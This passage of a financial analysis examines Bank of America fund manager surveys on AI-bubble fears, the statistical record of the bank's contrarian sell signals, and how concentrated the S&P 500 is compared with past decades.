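The question was therefore probably about whether there would be a bubble, so the 45% can't be read as a forecast of a crash. Comparing it with the 53% from November 2025 also doesn't show that fear had declined, because a manager who expected the bubble to be over by 2027 would answer yes to the earlier question and no to the later one.

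### Who expects a cut in AI spending?

In November, 52% of the managers surveyed expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in its capital expenditure within six months, or by about mid-May 2027. Such a cut could happen even if total spending on AI did not fall.

The chance that at least one company announces a spending cut can be much higher than the chance that any particular company does. Suppose a manager gives each of five hyperscalers a 13% chance of announcing a cut, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.87^5, or about 50%, so she would think a cut by at least one as likely as not, while expecting each individual company to keep spending. In practice the decisions are not independent, because all the hyperscalers depend on demand for AI. This makes the difference smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

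The bank had also changed the period it asked about. In September, 79% of managers expected no hyperscaler to announce a cut in 2026, and 14% expected one. In October, 30% expected a cut within six months. Concern may not have doubled, because September's question covered less than four months and a longer period gives companies more time to announce a cut. The increase from 30% in October to 52% in November is more reliable because both surveys used a six-month period.

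### Fear and selling

Until November 2026, fund managers were usually optimistic when many of them named an AI bubble as the top risk. In October 2025, when it first topped the list, their stock holdings were at an eight-month high. The following month, 45% named it, and managers held only 3.7% of their funds in cash. In February 2026 they were at their most optimistic since June 2021. In July, 45% again named the bubble, and FinanzNachrichten's *Das sagt der neue BofA-Fondsmanager-Survey* (2026) described the mood that month as extreme euphoria.

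This pattern broke in November 2026, when fewer managers named an AI bubble as a tail risk than at either of the two peaks, but managers cut their technology holdings far more sharply. The share who name this risk is evidently a poor guide to what managers will do.

The survey was also a poor guide to the coming fall in chip shares. According to Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026), a Bloomberg report in an Emirati newspaper, an index of semiconductor shares fell by 27% between early October and mid-November. Managers had answered the October survey from the 2nd to the 8th, around the time the fall began. The proportion who named an AI bubble was then lower than in any of the four previous surveys, and holdings of technology shares were at their highest in six years. By the time fear rose, chip shares had probably already lost much of that value,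 so in this one episode the managers' answers followed the market.

Even in November, fund managers did not retreat from shares in general. The net overweight in shares slipped only from 44% to 41%, average cash holdings fell from 3.9% to 3.6%, and just 3% of managers expected a recession. They moved money out of technology and increased their holdings of bonds. After the largest monthly cut to technology holdings in twenty years, more managers were still overweight in the sector than underweight.

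## Do the survey's sell signals predict falling share prices?

Fund managers' answers gave no warning of the autumn fall, but Bank of America still uses the survey to forecast share prices, treating very optimistic answers as a reason to sell. Two of its gauges were at "sell" in August 2026. World shares have on average done somewhat worse than usual in the month after a sell signal, but the evidence is limited, and several of the largest falls began without one.

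### The contrarian argument

Hartnett reasons that a fund with only 3.5% of its assets in cash has little left to buy shares, because it needs some of that cash to pay clients who withdraw. If most funds are in that position, prices stop rising unless money comes from elsewhere. When bad news leads managers to sell, few others have the cash to buy, so prices must fall further before buyers appear. JRJ reports that Hartnett's team applied this reasoning to the August results and concluded that, with positions so crowded and no steady supply of new money, any shock to growth, inflation or policy could cause sharp moves.

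One problem is that when fund managers spend their cash on existing shares, the money goes to the sellers, so the market as a whole has not run out of cash. Those sellers may, however, be less eager to buy than the managers were.

The managers in the survey also have little money compared with the market. If they kept 3.5% of their $525 billion in cash in August, that was about $18 billion. Investors put $32.9 billion into equity funds in the week to 5 August, according to 李 (Li, 2026) in *美银牛熊指标创2021年来新高！*. The bank treats its respondents as typical of other professionals, who manage far more, so its argument depends on those professionals behaving in the same way, not just on the $18 billion.

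Equity funds kept taking in new money even during the autumn fall, including $66.6 billion in the week to 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of America Says U.S. Stock Breadth Is Nearing Buy-Signal Threshold* (2026). Cash was only 3.6% of fund assets at the time. Hartnett also regards heavy inflows as a warning, because they suggest greed. A shortage of new money and heavy inflows can therefore both count as reasons to sell, which makes the argument hard to test.

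Cash as a percentage of a fund can also fall without the manager buying anything. Suppose a manager has $4 million in cash and $96 million in shares. If the shares rise by 15% to $110.4 million, her cash falls from 4% of the fund to 3.5%, though she still has $4 million to spend. A low cash reading may therefore partly reflect past gains in share prices.

The part of the argument about selling is more convincing. If most managers are overweight in the same shares, many of them may want to sell at the same time, as they did with technology in November. But something has to set off the selling, and we can't predict when that will happen from the amount of cash in a fund.

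### The cash rule and the Bull & Bear Indicator

The cash rule uses only the survey's figure for managers' average cash holding. According to BofA Securities' March 2025 report, the rule gives a signal to sell world shares when cash is at or below 4.0% and to buy them when it is at or above 5.0%. Between those levels, the rule is neutral.

The bank has not always published the same thresholds. The glossary in Bank of America's indicator guide *A change in the mix* (Samadhiya, Browning Platt and colleagues, 2024) puts the sell level at 3.5% and the buy level at 4.5%. August 2026's reading of 3.5% was a sell signal under both sets of thresholds, while May's 3.9% was a signal only under the first.

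The Bull & Bear Indicator runs from 0, for extreme pessimism, to 10, for extreme optimism. The bank's advice is to sell risky assets above 8 and buy them below 2. The indicator combines several kinds of data:

- how much fund managers hold in shares and cash, from the survey
- how hedge funds have invested
- flows of money into equity funds, high-yield bonds (the debt of riskier companies) and emerging-market debt
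- credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments
- breadth, or how widely share indexes around the world are rising

Li reports that the indicator stood at 9.7 in early August 2026, its highest since 2021. Managers' holdings of shares were higher than in 99% of the indicator's history, and equity inflows were higher than in 97% of it. The fund manager survey supplies only part of the indicator, although Edwards (2025), in *The bulls are too bullish*, writes that the indicator comes from the survey.

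When the indicator reached 8.0 in May 2026, the causes included a record monthly jump in managers' equity holdings and a fall in their cash to 3.9%, according to *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026). The same fall in cash had just triggered the cash rule. Because the two sell signals share some data, getting both at once is weaker confirmation than getting two signals from separate data.

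### The published record

The most detailed figures for the cash rule date from 2024. BNN Bloomberg's *Global Stocks Optimism Flashes Sell Signal BofA Survey Shows* (2024) reported 11 sell signals since 2011, after which world shares fell by an average of 2.5% over one month and 0.8% over three months. Two months later, the bank counted 12 earlier signals, with average falls of 2.4% and 0.7% over the same periods.

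In May, investingLive (2026) reported a median fall of 1% after 24 sell signals in 15 years, but did not say over what period the fall was measured. Edwards reported 16 signals from the Bull & Bear Indicator since 2002, while in June 董 (Dong, 2026) gave figures for 17 in *“空头”美银Hartnett“更悲观”了*.

| Signal | Cases | Result for shares | How often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash rule, 2011 to October 2024 | 11 | Average –2.5% after one month, –0.8% after three | – |
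| Cash rule, 15 years to May 2026 | 24 | Median –1%, horizon not given | At least half |
| Bull & Bear, 2002 to December 2025 | 16 | Average –2.4% | 63% |
| Bull & Bear, 2002 to June 2026 | 17 | Average –2% to –3% after two to three months | About 60% |

At least half of the 24 results were falls of 1% or more, because the median was –1%.

Results varied widely around these averages. Edwards gives an average drawdown of 8.5% within three months of a Bull & Bear signal, and Dong puts the largest drawdowns at 15% to 20%. A drawdown is a fall from a high point to a later low, so a market can have one and still end the period higher. Shares that moved at random with their usual volatility, about 15% a year, would have an average drawdown of roughly 8% in any three months, so 8.5% would be close to normal. If the bank instead measured each fall from the day of the signal, about 5% would be normal,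 and 8.5% would be distinctly worse than usual.

The press has sometimes made the record sound more reliable than it is. Bloomberg's *BofA Says Stocks Flash Sell Signal After Cash Holdings Tumble* (2024) stated that investors had lost 2.4% in the following month "every time" the rule was triggered, but that figure was the average of 12 different results.

In December 2025, investingLive reported that world shares tend to lose about 2% in the month after the survey's cash level drops below 3.5%. That figure is probably based on four earlier months or fewer. August 2026's 3.5% was the sixth-lowest reading since 1998, so at most five were lower, and one of those was December 2025's own 3.3%.

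### How much can 24 cases show?

A fall after a signal is informative only if it's worse than what shares usually do. Over long periods, world shares have returned very roughly 8% a year, which is about 0.6% a month or 2% over three months. If the median of –1% refers to one month, it is about 1.6 percentage points below normal.

Monthly returns vary far more than that. Their standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is about 4 percentage points. With 24 independent cases, the margin of error on the median is about 2 points either way. The true median could plausibly be anywhere from –3% to +1%, a range that includes the ordinary monthly return of 0.6%.

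The 24 cases are probably not independent, either. The bank counted 12 signals from 2011 until just before December 2024, so reaching 24 would have required 12 more in the next year and a half. If a signal means a drop in cash from above 4% to 4% or below, cash must rise above 4% again before the next one, so 18 monthly surveys allow at most nine signals. The later count seems to use a different definition, perhaps including every month in which cash stayed low. Neighbouring months often belong to the same rise or fall in the market, so 24 of them contain less information than 24 separate episodes.

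The older average is better evidence for the rule. A loss of 2.4% is 3 points worse than a normal month's return, slightly more than the margin of error for 12 cases, so chance alone would not often produce it. But after three months the average loss had shrunk to 0.7%, and its difference from a normal return was well within the margin of error. If the effect is real, it seems to last about a month.

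The Bull & Bear record of 10 successes in 16 cases (63%) also looks better than luck at first. If a success means that world shares fell over the next three months, and they fall in about a third of all three-month periods, chance would produce 10 or more successes only about 2% of the time.

These calculations assume that the bank chose its rules before seeing the results. Samadhiya and colleagues warn that back-tests, which apply a rule to past data, have "the full benefit of hindsight", so designers can adjust a method until it performs well. The bank may have chosen a 4% threshold because it fitted past data better than 3.5% or 4.5%. The guide also covers more than 80 indicators, including one for sales of Chinese liquor. If 80 indicators had no predictive value, about four would still pass a test by chance if each had a 5% probability of passing.

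A sounder test would count only the signals that came after the bank had fixed a rule, and there are few of them. The December 2024 signal did well. From 17 December until cash rose back above 4% in March 2025, world shares lost 5% and the S&P 500 lost 9%, according to BofA Securities. But the S&P 500 did not peak until 19 February, and *Growth expectations have plummeted* (McKenna, 2025) connects the fall with President Trump's tariffs. Low cash did not predict the tariffs, though it may have made the market more fragile.

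### Large falls that began without a signal

BofA Securities also lists 16 falls in the S&P 500 since 1998, nearly all of 10% or more, with managers' average cash at the start of each. Only five began with cash at 4% or less. Under the thresholds of 4% and 5%, three began when the rule was neutral and eight when it was at "buy". The list includes four falls of more than 20%:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Size | Cash at the start | Cash rule |
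|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 to October 2002 | 49% | 6.6% | Buy |
| October 2007 to March 2009 | 57% | 4.0% | Sell |
| February to March 2020 | 34% | 4.0% | Sell |
| January to October 2022 | 25% | 5.0% | Buy |

The first row matters most for a warning about an AI bubble because it covers the dot-com crash. Managers held plenty of cash when the crash began, so an investor following today's rule would have bought shares at the peak. However, managers generally held more cash in those years, so a threshold suited to the period might have worked better. The table can't show how often cash was low and no fall followed, because it lists only falls.

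The Bull & Bear Indicator has a similar limit. If the worst drawdown after any of its signals was 20%, no signal came just before a fall like that of early 2020, when the S&P 500 lost a third of its value in five weeks. The records of both gauges cover mostly ordinary setbacks, so they are of little use for estimating the chance of a crash.

### The signals of December 2025 and May 2026

Rimmer reported in *Fund managers hold record low in cash as sentiment hits four-year high* that cash fell from 3.7% in November 2025 to a record low of 3.3% in December. November's 3.7% had already put the cash rule at "sell". The Bull & Bear Indicator also moved to "sell" in the week of the December survey, rising from 7.9 to 8.5.

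Shares rose at first, so anyone who sold in December had missed gains by 30 January 2026. By that date, 89% of the national share indexes that the bank follows stood above both their 50-day and 200-day moving averages, according to *BofA's Hartnett says markets at extreme optimism, new sell signal issued* (2026). This triggered a third sell rule, which is based on breadth.

In late March, three months after the signal, 67% of the companies in the S&P 500 were more than 10% below their highs, according to Longport. Many of those highs dated from before December, so the figure doesn't measure how much the index lost after the signal. As in early 2025, the fall in share prices followed a political shock, this time the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. Fund managers' cash rose to 4.3%, which ended the sell signal but was too low for a buy signal.

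In May both gauges returned to "sell". Hartnett's team saw a case for taking some profits but did not yet advise it, because it thought investors would keep their shares until several very large companies had gone public. By mid-June the team was advising investors to sell. Dong reported that technology funds had just taken in a record $12.3 billion in a week, and share prices were still rising.

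The S&P 500 then reached a record on 13 August, three months after the May signal, so the signal was wrong over that period. Bull & Bear signals usually last one to three months, according to JRJ, and the May signal was near the end of that range when the August survey came out.

### Share prices from August to December 2026

The warning in the August readings had been in force since May. The S&P 500 ended 2025 at about 6,845 and had gained at least 10% by 10 August, so it stood at 7,530 or more in the week before the survey results appeared.

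| Date in 2026 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| 10 August | At least 7,530 |
| Early October | 7,722 |
| 20 November | About 7,180 |
| 27 November | 7,297 |
| 1 December | 7,404 |
| 4 December | About 7,300 |

The August signal had little visible effect in its first weeks. To have lost the average 2.4% by early October, the S&P 500 would have had to be above 7,900 in August, up more than 15% since New Year, which is possible but unlikely.

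Shares fell afterwards, and chip shares lost far more than the rest of the market. By 20 November, almost exactly three months after the survey results, the S&P 500 had lost 7% since early October and at least 4.6% since 10 August. The 20 November level is worked back from the 1.6% gain that EconoTimes' *Wall Street Ends Thanksgiving Week Higher* (2026) reported for the following week. Shares normally gain about 2% in three months, so this was a poor result, in the direction the signal implied.

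World shares fell as well. EconoTimes reported on 20 November that 68% of the indexes in the bank's breadth measure were "oversold", close to the 88% that would trigger a contrarian buy signal. The bank's strategists saw room for a short-term rebound, even though managers' cash level of 3.6% still triggered a contrarian sell signal under the bank's cash rule.

Share prices then partly recovered. The S&P 500 stood at 7,404 on 1 December, when AI shares led the gains (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026). On 4 December the index fell 1.4% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat*, 2026). That left the S&P 500 almost exactly where it had been a week earlier (Der Stieg, *Beneath the Index*, 2026).

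The warning failed over the three months from May but worked over the three months from August, although the gauges had been at "sell" all summer. A signal that stays on for half a year will often be followed by a fall at some point. An investor who sold at the end of 2025, two weeks after December's signals, and stayed out would have missed a gain of nearly 7% in the S&P 500, even after the autumn losses.

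### Research on investors' expectations

Research on investor surveys gives the contrarian view some support. Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer, in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), compared six measures of what people expected from US shares between 1963 and 2011. Expectations were highest when prices had recently risen and shares were expensive. At those times, standard financial models based on measures such as prices relative to dividends implied low future returns. Actual returns also tended to be lower after high expectations, but this link was weaker.

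Their respondents differ from Bank of America's in that few managed other people's money. They included ordinary households, members of an association of individual investors, investment newsletter writers and company finance chiefs.

Tajinder Dhillon, of the financial data company LSEG, compared two of the same surveys with the S&P 500 and found them poor at identifying turning points. He found no level at which optimism reliably became excessive. This is compatible with Greenwood and Shleifer's results, because a survey can be loosely related to returns over a year or more and still be useless for choosing when to sell.

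The evidence is mixed on whether professionals make the same mistake. In *Equity Return Expectations and Portfolios* (2024), Magnus Dahlquist and Markus Ibert found that large asset managers published lower forecasts for share returns, relative to safe assets, when shares were expensive. In *The Return Expectations of Public Pension Funds* (2022), Aleksandar Andonov and Joshua Rauh found a pattern closer to that of households. US pension funds that had earned more in the past expected to earn more in the future.

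Both groups resemble the Bank of America panel more than households do, since many of the panel's members also invest for institutions. But the asset managers' forecasts typically cover many years, while most of the bank's respondents look less than a year ahead, so a manager can expect poor returns over ten years and still hold very little cash this quarter.

BofA Securities notes that managers' expectations for world growth have moved together with the S&P 500's change over the previous year, which fits the pattern of optimism following prices. If managers become optimistic because shares have risen, their optimism adds little information beyond the index itself.

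## Is the S&P 500 more concentrated than at any time in 60 years?

The S&P 500 is more concentrated than at any time in 60 years if concentration means the combined weight of the five or ten largest companies. At the end of August 2026 the five companies in the warning made up about 30% of the index, compared with 27.5% for the five largest in June 1965. The five in the warning had already passed the 1960s level by the end of 2024. It is harder to say whether the index is more concentrated than ever, because it dates only from 1957 and the data for earlier decades cover a different set of companies.

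### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure is the top-five share, which adds up the five largest index weights. If w₁ is the weight of the largest company, w₂ that of the next largest and so on, then

top-five share = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅

The top-ten share adds the next five weights. Neither measure reflects how the weight is divided within the group. The top-five share is 30% both in an index whose five largest companies are weighted at 6% each and in one whose largest company is at 26% and next four are at 1% each, but a bad year for the largest company would do far more damage to the second index.

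The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) does reflect this difference. It is the sum of the squared weights of all n companies:

HHI = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

Axios' *Stock market is more concentrated than ever, raising risks* (2024) notes that the HHI is better known from antitrust enforcement, where officials apply it to companies' market shares. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so a company with a 6% weight adds 0.0036 to the HHI, 36 times as much as a company with a 1% weight.

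Dividing one by the HHI gives the effective number of stocks, which is how many equally weighted stocks would be as concentrated as the index. If all 500 companies had the same weight of 0.2%, the HHI would be 500 × 0.002² = 0.002 and the effective number would be 500.

Suppose that five companies have 6% each and the other 495 share the remaining 70% equally, at about 0.14% each. The five add 5 × 0.06² = 0.018 to the HHI and the 495 add only about 0.001. The total is about 0.019, so the effective number is about 53. If one of the five had 26% and the other four had 1% each, the effective number would be between 14 and 15.

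Some publications calculate the HHI from percentages instead of fractions. Ganti (2021), writing for S&P Dow Jones Indices, gives a value of 20 for 500 equally weighted stocks. Dividing by 10,000 converts this to the 0.002 above.

All four measures use only the stocks' weights. They don't account for whether the stocks tend to rise and fall together, so a count of 53 effective stocks overstates an index's diversification if those stocks all depend on AI.

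### The weights of the five companies

Index funds publish their holdings, which closely match the index weights. Stock Alarm, a website for investors, has an undated list of the holdings of Vanguard's S&P 500 fund, but the share prices it implies fit the end of August 2026. Apple's weight in the fund was 87% of Nvidia's, which also fits the market values that Webull gave for early September, when Apple was worth 88% as much as Nvidia.

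The other two columns below show the weights in SPY, another large fund that tracks the index. The mid-2026 weights come from a regulatory filing reproduced in Equibles' *SPY · Spdr S&P 500 ETF Trust ETF*, and the October weights come from a second Stock Alarm list. Both dates are estimates.

| Company | Mid-2026 | End of August 2026 | About October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.52% | 8.09% | 8.57% |
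| Apple | 6.59% | 7.04% | 7.21% |
| Microsoft | 4.30% | 5.70% | 5.82% |
| Alphabet | 5.84% | 5.41% | 5.45% |
| Amazon | 3.62% | 3.85% | 3.73% |
| All five | 27.87% | 30.09% | 30.78% |

Capital Group's figure of 30% for 31 July agrees with these weights. Microsoft accounted for well over half of the increase between mid-year and the end of August, and Nvidia for about a quarter. Nvidia's weight has probably fallen since October, because chip shares then lost much more than the rest of the index.

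The August weights also put an upper limit on the effective number of stocks. The ten largest companies add 0.0209 to the HHI, and the others add at least 0.0008, the amount if they were all the same size. The HHI was therefore at least 0.0217, and the effective number was at most about 46. This is lower than the 53 in the example because Nvidia and Apple were both well above 6%.

### Why do the top-ten figures for 2026 differ?

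Figures for the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 in the summer of 2026 ranged from about 37% to 43%. Bank of Texas' *By the Numbers* (2026) gave about 37% in July, and HSBC Asset Management's *10 stocks now make up 38 per cent of the S&P 500* (2026) gave 37.6%. Capital Group put the share at over 39% at the end of July. Carlson's *It's a Concentrated World* (2026) put it at almost 40% in early September. InvestmentNews' *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (2026) gave the highest figure, 43%, which it attributed to RBC Wealth Management.

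The gap between HSBC and Capital Group probably comes from how they count Alphabet, which has two classes of shares in the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) lists each class separately, so Alphabet takes up two of the top ten places. In the August weights, the ten largest lines add up to 37.9% of the index. If Alphabet is counted once, JPMorgan Chase becomes the tenth company and the total rises to 39.3%. The difference is larger for the top five, which make up 27.7% by share class and 30.1% by company.

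The date affects the measured concentration about as much. The ten largest holdings in the SPY fund made up 36.4% of it in the middle of the year and 39.2% around October.

Publishers also differ in whether they count all of a company's shares or only those that trade freely. This can greatly change a single company's weight. SpaceX was worth roughly $2 trillion when it joined the Nasdaq-100 in June 2026, but only about $85 billion of its shares traded freely. According to InvestmentNews, its starting weight was about 1.3%, when a company of its size would otherwise have had 3% to 4%. The effect on the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 is probably small, because leaving out founders' holdings lowers both the value of those companies and the value of the whole index.

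The choice of index can matter far more. In December 2025 the ten largest constituents made up 54.2% of the S&P 100, a narrower index of very large companies, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Benchmarking Blue Chips*. The ten largest companies made up less of the whole US stock market, 36.5% on 30 September 2025, according to the Center for Research in Security Prices, a data provider (CRSP (2025)). The 500 largest companies were 91% of the market that day, so the ten made up about 40% of the combined value of those 500.

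None of this explains the 43% figure, which is higher than the ten largest companies' combined share even in October. RBC Wealth Management's *The Narrowing Of Focus* gave about 41% for 2025 and 23% for 2000, while Brockman and Goldman Sachs give 27% for the dot-com bubble. RBC's figures therefore show a steeper rise than other publishers' do. For August 2026, 39.3%, counted by company, is a better estimate than 43%.

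### Bank of America's "AI Big 10"

Bank of America tracks an "AI Big 10", made up of the five companies plus Meta, Tesla and the chip companies Broadcom, Micron and AMD. The bank chose them for their connection with AI, not their size. The *Weekly Market Update* (2026) from Goelzer, a US investment adviser, put the group at roughly 39% of the S&P 500 on 24 June. A week later, the Chinese financial website 中财网 reported 41% in *AI泡沫警报！十大巨头占标普41%* (2026).

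The bank's 41% for the AI Big 10 and HSBC's 37.6% for the ten largest companies must come from different dates or methods, because no ten companies can weigh more than the ten largest. At the end of August the two groups differed by one company, with JPMorgan among the ten largest instead of AMD. By October AMD had overtaken JPMorgan and the two groups were identical, making up 40.8% of the S&P 500.

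The bank compares the group with the peaks of earlier booms. Goelzer lists those peaks as about 63% for railroads in the late 1800s, 36% for utilities and industrial companies in the early twentieth century, 40% for the "Nifty Fifty" in the early 1970s, 44% for Japan in the late 1980s, and 41% for technology, media and telecommunications in the late 1990s.

These percentages measure different things. The Nifty Fifty were about fifty popular growth companies, so 41% in ten companies is much more concentrated than 40% in fifty. The figure for Japan matches Capital Group's figure for Japanese shares in the MSCI World, an index of developed countries' markets, and doesn't measure the weights of companies in a US index.

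The 41% for the late 1990s must refer to whole industries, because the ten largest companies made up only 27% of the S&P 500 at the time. A fairer comparison would use whole industries today as well. Information technology was 37% of the index at the end of July 2026, or about 48% with Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which S&P Dow Jones Indices places in other sectors. Technology is therefore a larger part of the index than it was in the dot-com bubble, although the bank gives 41% for both periods.

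### The source of the 60-year claim

The claim in the August 2026 reports probably goes back to January 2025, when GuruFocus' *Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Alphabet Drive S&P 500 Market Concentration* (2025) named the same five companies and described a "60-Year High". GuruFocus' *Tech Titans Take Over* reported that the figures came from Bianco Research, which put the five at 28.8% of the index at the end of 2024 and the five largest companies of 1964 (AT&T, General Motors, Exxon, IBM and Texaco) at 27.6%. The comparison was about twenty months old by August 2026, though the five companies' share had grown since.

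Data from the company that runs the index support Bianco's figure. *In the Shadows of Giants* (Edwards and Didio, 2026) gives the June 1965 weights of the ten largest companies. The table shows them beside the weights at the end of August 2026.

| Place in the index | June 1965 | End of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AT&T, 9.11% | Nvidia, 8.09% |
| 2 | General Motors, 7.06% | Apple, 7.04% |
| 3 | Standard Oil of New Jersey (now Exxon), 4.36% | Microsoft, 5.70% |
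| 4 | IBM, 4.15% | Alphabet, 5.41% |
| 5 | Du Pont, 2.80% | Amazon, 3.85% |
| Top-five share | 27.5% | 30.1% |
| Top-ten share | 38.2% | 39.3% |
| Effective number of stocks | At most 48 | At most 46 |

The two largest companies of 1965 together made up a larger share of the index than Nvidia and Apple do now. The increase in the top-five share comes entirely from the companies in third, fourth and fifth place. The largest company's weight is not a 60-year record, since AT&T was at 9.11% and IBM later reached 9.04%.

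The HHI also differs little between the two dates. The ten largest companies contributed 0.0201 to it in 1965 and 0.0209 in 2026, a difference small enough that the weights of the other 490 companies could reverse it.

The top-ten share passed its 1965 level only recently. In June 2025 it was still 0.09 percentage points lower. The changes that Edwards and Didio report for each decade make it possible to work out the levels in between:

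| June of | Top-ten share of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 38.2% |
| 1975 | 29.1% |
| 1985 | 19.5% |
| 1995 | 17.7% |
| 2005 | 20.9% |
| 2015 | 17.8% |
| 2025 | 38.2% |

Nearly all of the increase since 1995 came in the last of these decades. The top-five share rose just as quickly. The five largest companies made up less than 14.5% of the index in 2019, according to The Irrelevant Investor. In July 2020 they passed 20% for the first time since 1979, according to SentimenTrader's *The top 5 have set a new record*.

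S&P's figures start in June 1965, so when Edwards and Didio write that nobody had seen such concentration "since the mid-1960s", they are comparing it with the first number in their data. The index also excluded banks and other financial companies until 1976. Including them in 1965 would have given AT&T and the other giants somewhat smaller weights, so today's concentration probably exceeds 1965's by a little more than the table suggests.

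### Was the index more concentrated before 1965?

Fortune (2020) stated that the ten largest companies made up more than 50% of the S&P 500 at one point in the early 1960s, which, if correct, would make today's concentration look ordinary. Its figure for 1965 was 34%, about 4 percentage points below S&P's own figure for June of that year. Part of that gap could come from Fortune using a different month.

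The 50% figure is probably wrong. In *Stock Market Concentration*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2024) measured the ten largest companies' share of the whole US stock market from 1950 to 2023. Before the recent rise, that share peaked at 30% in 1963. If the same ten companies had made up 50% of the S&P 500, the index would have been worth at most 60% of the market. That is hard to believe, because CRSP found that the 500 largest companies made up 77% of the market in 1980 and 91% in 2025. The 50% figure could have come from a database that lacked many of the smaller companies of the early 1960s.

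The S&P 500 may have been as concentrated in its first years, the late 1950s, as it is now. Vanguard calculated from CRSP data that the ten largest companies then made up roughly 32% of the US market. If the index covered between 77% and 91% of the market, as the 500 largest companies did in 1980 and 2025, the ten made up between 35% and 41% of the index. The present 39% falls inside that range. Such an early peak would rule out the claim that the index is more concentrated than ever, but would not contradict a claim about the past 60 years.

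S&P introduced the 500-stock index to the press on 27 February 1957, according to the company's history of its indexes, *The Dow and the S&P 500*. The index's daily predecessor had only 90 stocks. Any statement about the concentration of the S&P 500 before 1957 must therefore refer to another index or to the market as a whole.

### Since 1994, 1970, 1932 or 1875?

Other publications compare the present with very different years, but they disagree less than they seem to. Most find that concentration is at its highest level in their data, and their data begin at different times.

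| Claim | What it measures | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Highest since at least 1994 (HSBC Asset Management) | HHI | S&P 500 |
| Highest since 1970 (Wang) | Shares of the 5, 10 and 20 largest | S&P 500 |
| Highest in about 50 years (Bank of England, 2025) | Share of the 5 largest | S&P 500 |
| Highest in 60 years (Bianco Research) | Share of the 5 largest | S&P 500 |
| Highest since 1932 (attributed to Goldman Sachs) | Probably the share of the 10 largest | Probably the whole US market |
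| Highest since 1875 (Taylor) | Share of the 10 largest | The 500 most valuable US companies |

The figures since 1970 come from Wang's *Exploring the U.S. Mega-Cap Landscape*, also published by S&P Dow Jones Indices. HSBC's "at least 1994" is the most cautious wording of the six because it allows for higher readings before 1994. The 1965 weights show that the HHI was close to its present level that year.

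The comparison with 1932 fits CRSP's data, which begin in the 1920s. The ten largest companies' share of the US market peaked at 37.3% in May 1932 and stayed below that for more than ninety years. It then reached 37.7% on 31 October 2025, according to Morningstar's *Stock Market Concentration Has Surpassed Its 1930s Peak. Should Investors Worry?* (2026). From that day, "the highest since 1932" was an understatement, because concentration had passed its 1932 peak.

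The margin was only 0.4 percentage points, but the true difference is probably larger because CRSP's records for 1932 cover only companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Adding companies that traded elsewhere would lower the share of the ten largest. The 1932 peak came almost three years after the 1929 crash, near the bottom of the market, so it was not a sign of excited investors.

Bryan Taylor, an economist at the data company Finaeon, goes back furthest, comparing the ten most valuable US companies with the 500 most valuable since 1875, the first year for which he could find 500. Advisor Perspectives (2024) reported that concentration in his data was at a record in the summer of 2024. *Stock Market Concentration Hits New Highs* (Taylor, 2025) reported an all-time high of 38.0% for July 2025, above the 37.3% of December 2024.

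This was slightly premature, since the figure for June 1965 is 38.2% in S&P's data. Mauboussin and Callahan also cite an estimate by the finance professors Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton that the ten largest companies made up 38% of the whole US market in 1900. CRSP's figure for October 2025 is almost the same, and estimates for 1900 are surely not accurate to within a percentage point. Concentration in 2026 is at or near the highest level in about 125 years of data, but nobody can show that it is a record for the whole period.

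### Other countries

At the end of 2023, the US stock market was less concentrated than most other large markets, with its ten largest companies making up 27% of the total. Mauboussin and Callahan compared twelve of the largest national markets and found that only China, Japan and India were less concentrated than the US. Canada, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Germany, Australia, France and Switzerland were more concentrated, and Switzerland was the most concentrated of all.

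US market concentration has risen a great deal since 2023, but the country's ranking among national markets has barely changed. In September 2026 Carlson, who manages money at a US advisory firm, cited a JPMorgan chart showing that only Japan and India were less concentrated than the United States. In South Korea, the ten largest companies made up around 80% of the market, and two of them made up almost half.

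Stock markets abroad have also been highly concentrated before. Mauboussin and Callahan cite research on 47 national markets between 1989 and 2011, in which the ten largest companies made up an average of 48% of the market. In 2001 their share was above 80% in Finland and Switzerland. The phone maker Nokia alone made up about two-thirds of the Finnish market at its peak in the early 2000s.

Carlson uses the comparison to reassure people who own US index funds, but it should reassure them only a little. Small countries have few large listed companies, so one or two successful exporters can easily dominate their markets. The United States had about 3,700 listed companies in September 2025, even though the number had halved since 1997. Japan, India and China are closer to the United States in size, and at least two of the three have less concentrated markets.

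An investor in Finland could also spread her risk by buying foreign shares. That does less to reduce the risk from a few large American companies, because US companies make up nearly 64% of the MSCI All Country World Index, which covers rich and developing countries. If the five companies are about 30% of the US part, they make up roughly 19% of a fund that tracks the index. At the end of 2023, the ten largest companies in the index together made up 19%.

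## Why do five companies make up so much of the index?

The largest companies make up so much of the S&P 500 mainly because they earn a large part of its profits. Investors also pay more for each dollar of those profits than for a dollar earned elsewhere in the index, though technology shares are much cheaper by this measure than they were in 2000. Money flowing into index funds may have raised the largest companies' share prices further, but researchers disagree about how much.

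### Profits and valuations

A price-earnings ratio is the number of dollars investors pay for each dollar of a company's yearly profit. By definition, then,

price = profit per share × price-earnings ratio

A share that earns $5 a year and has a price-to-earnings ratio of 20 costs $100. If the profit doubles to $10 and the ratio rises to 30, the price triples to $300. Profits account for a factor of 2 and valuation for a factor of 1.5.

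Index weights can be split in the same way:

index weight = share of index profits × (company's price-earnings ratio ÷ index's price-earnings ratio)

A company that earns 5% of the index's profits makes up 5% of the index if its price-to-earnings ratio equals the index's, and 10% if its ratio is twice as high.

### Nvidia and Apple since 2022

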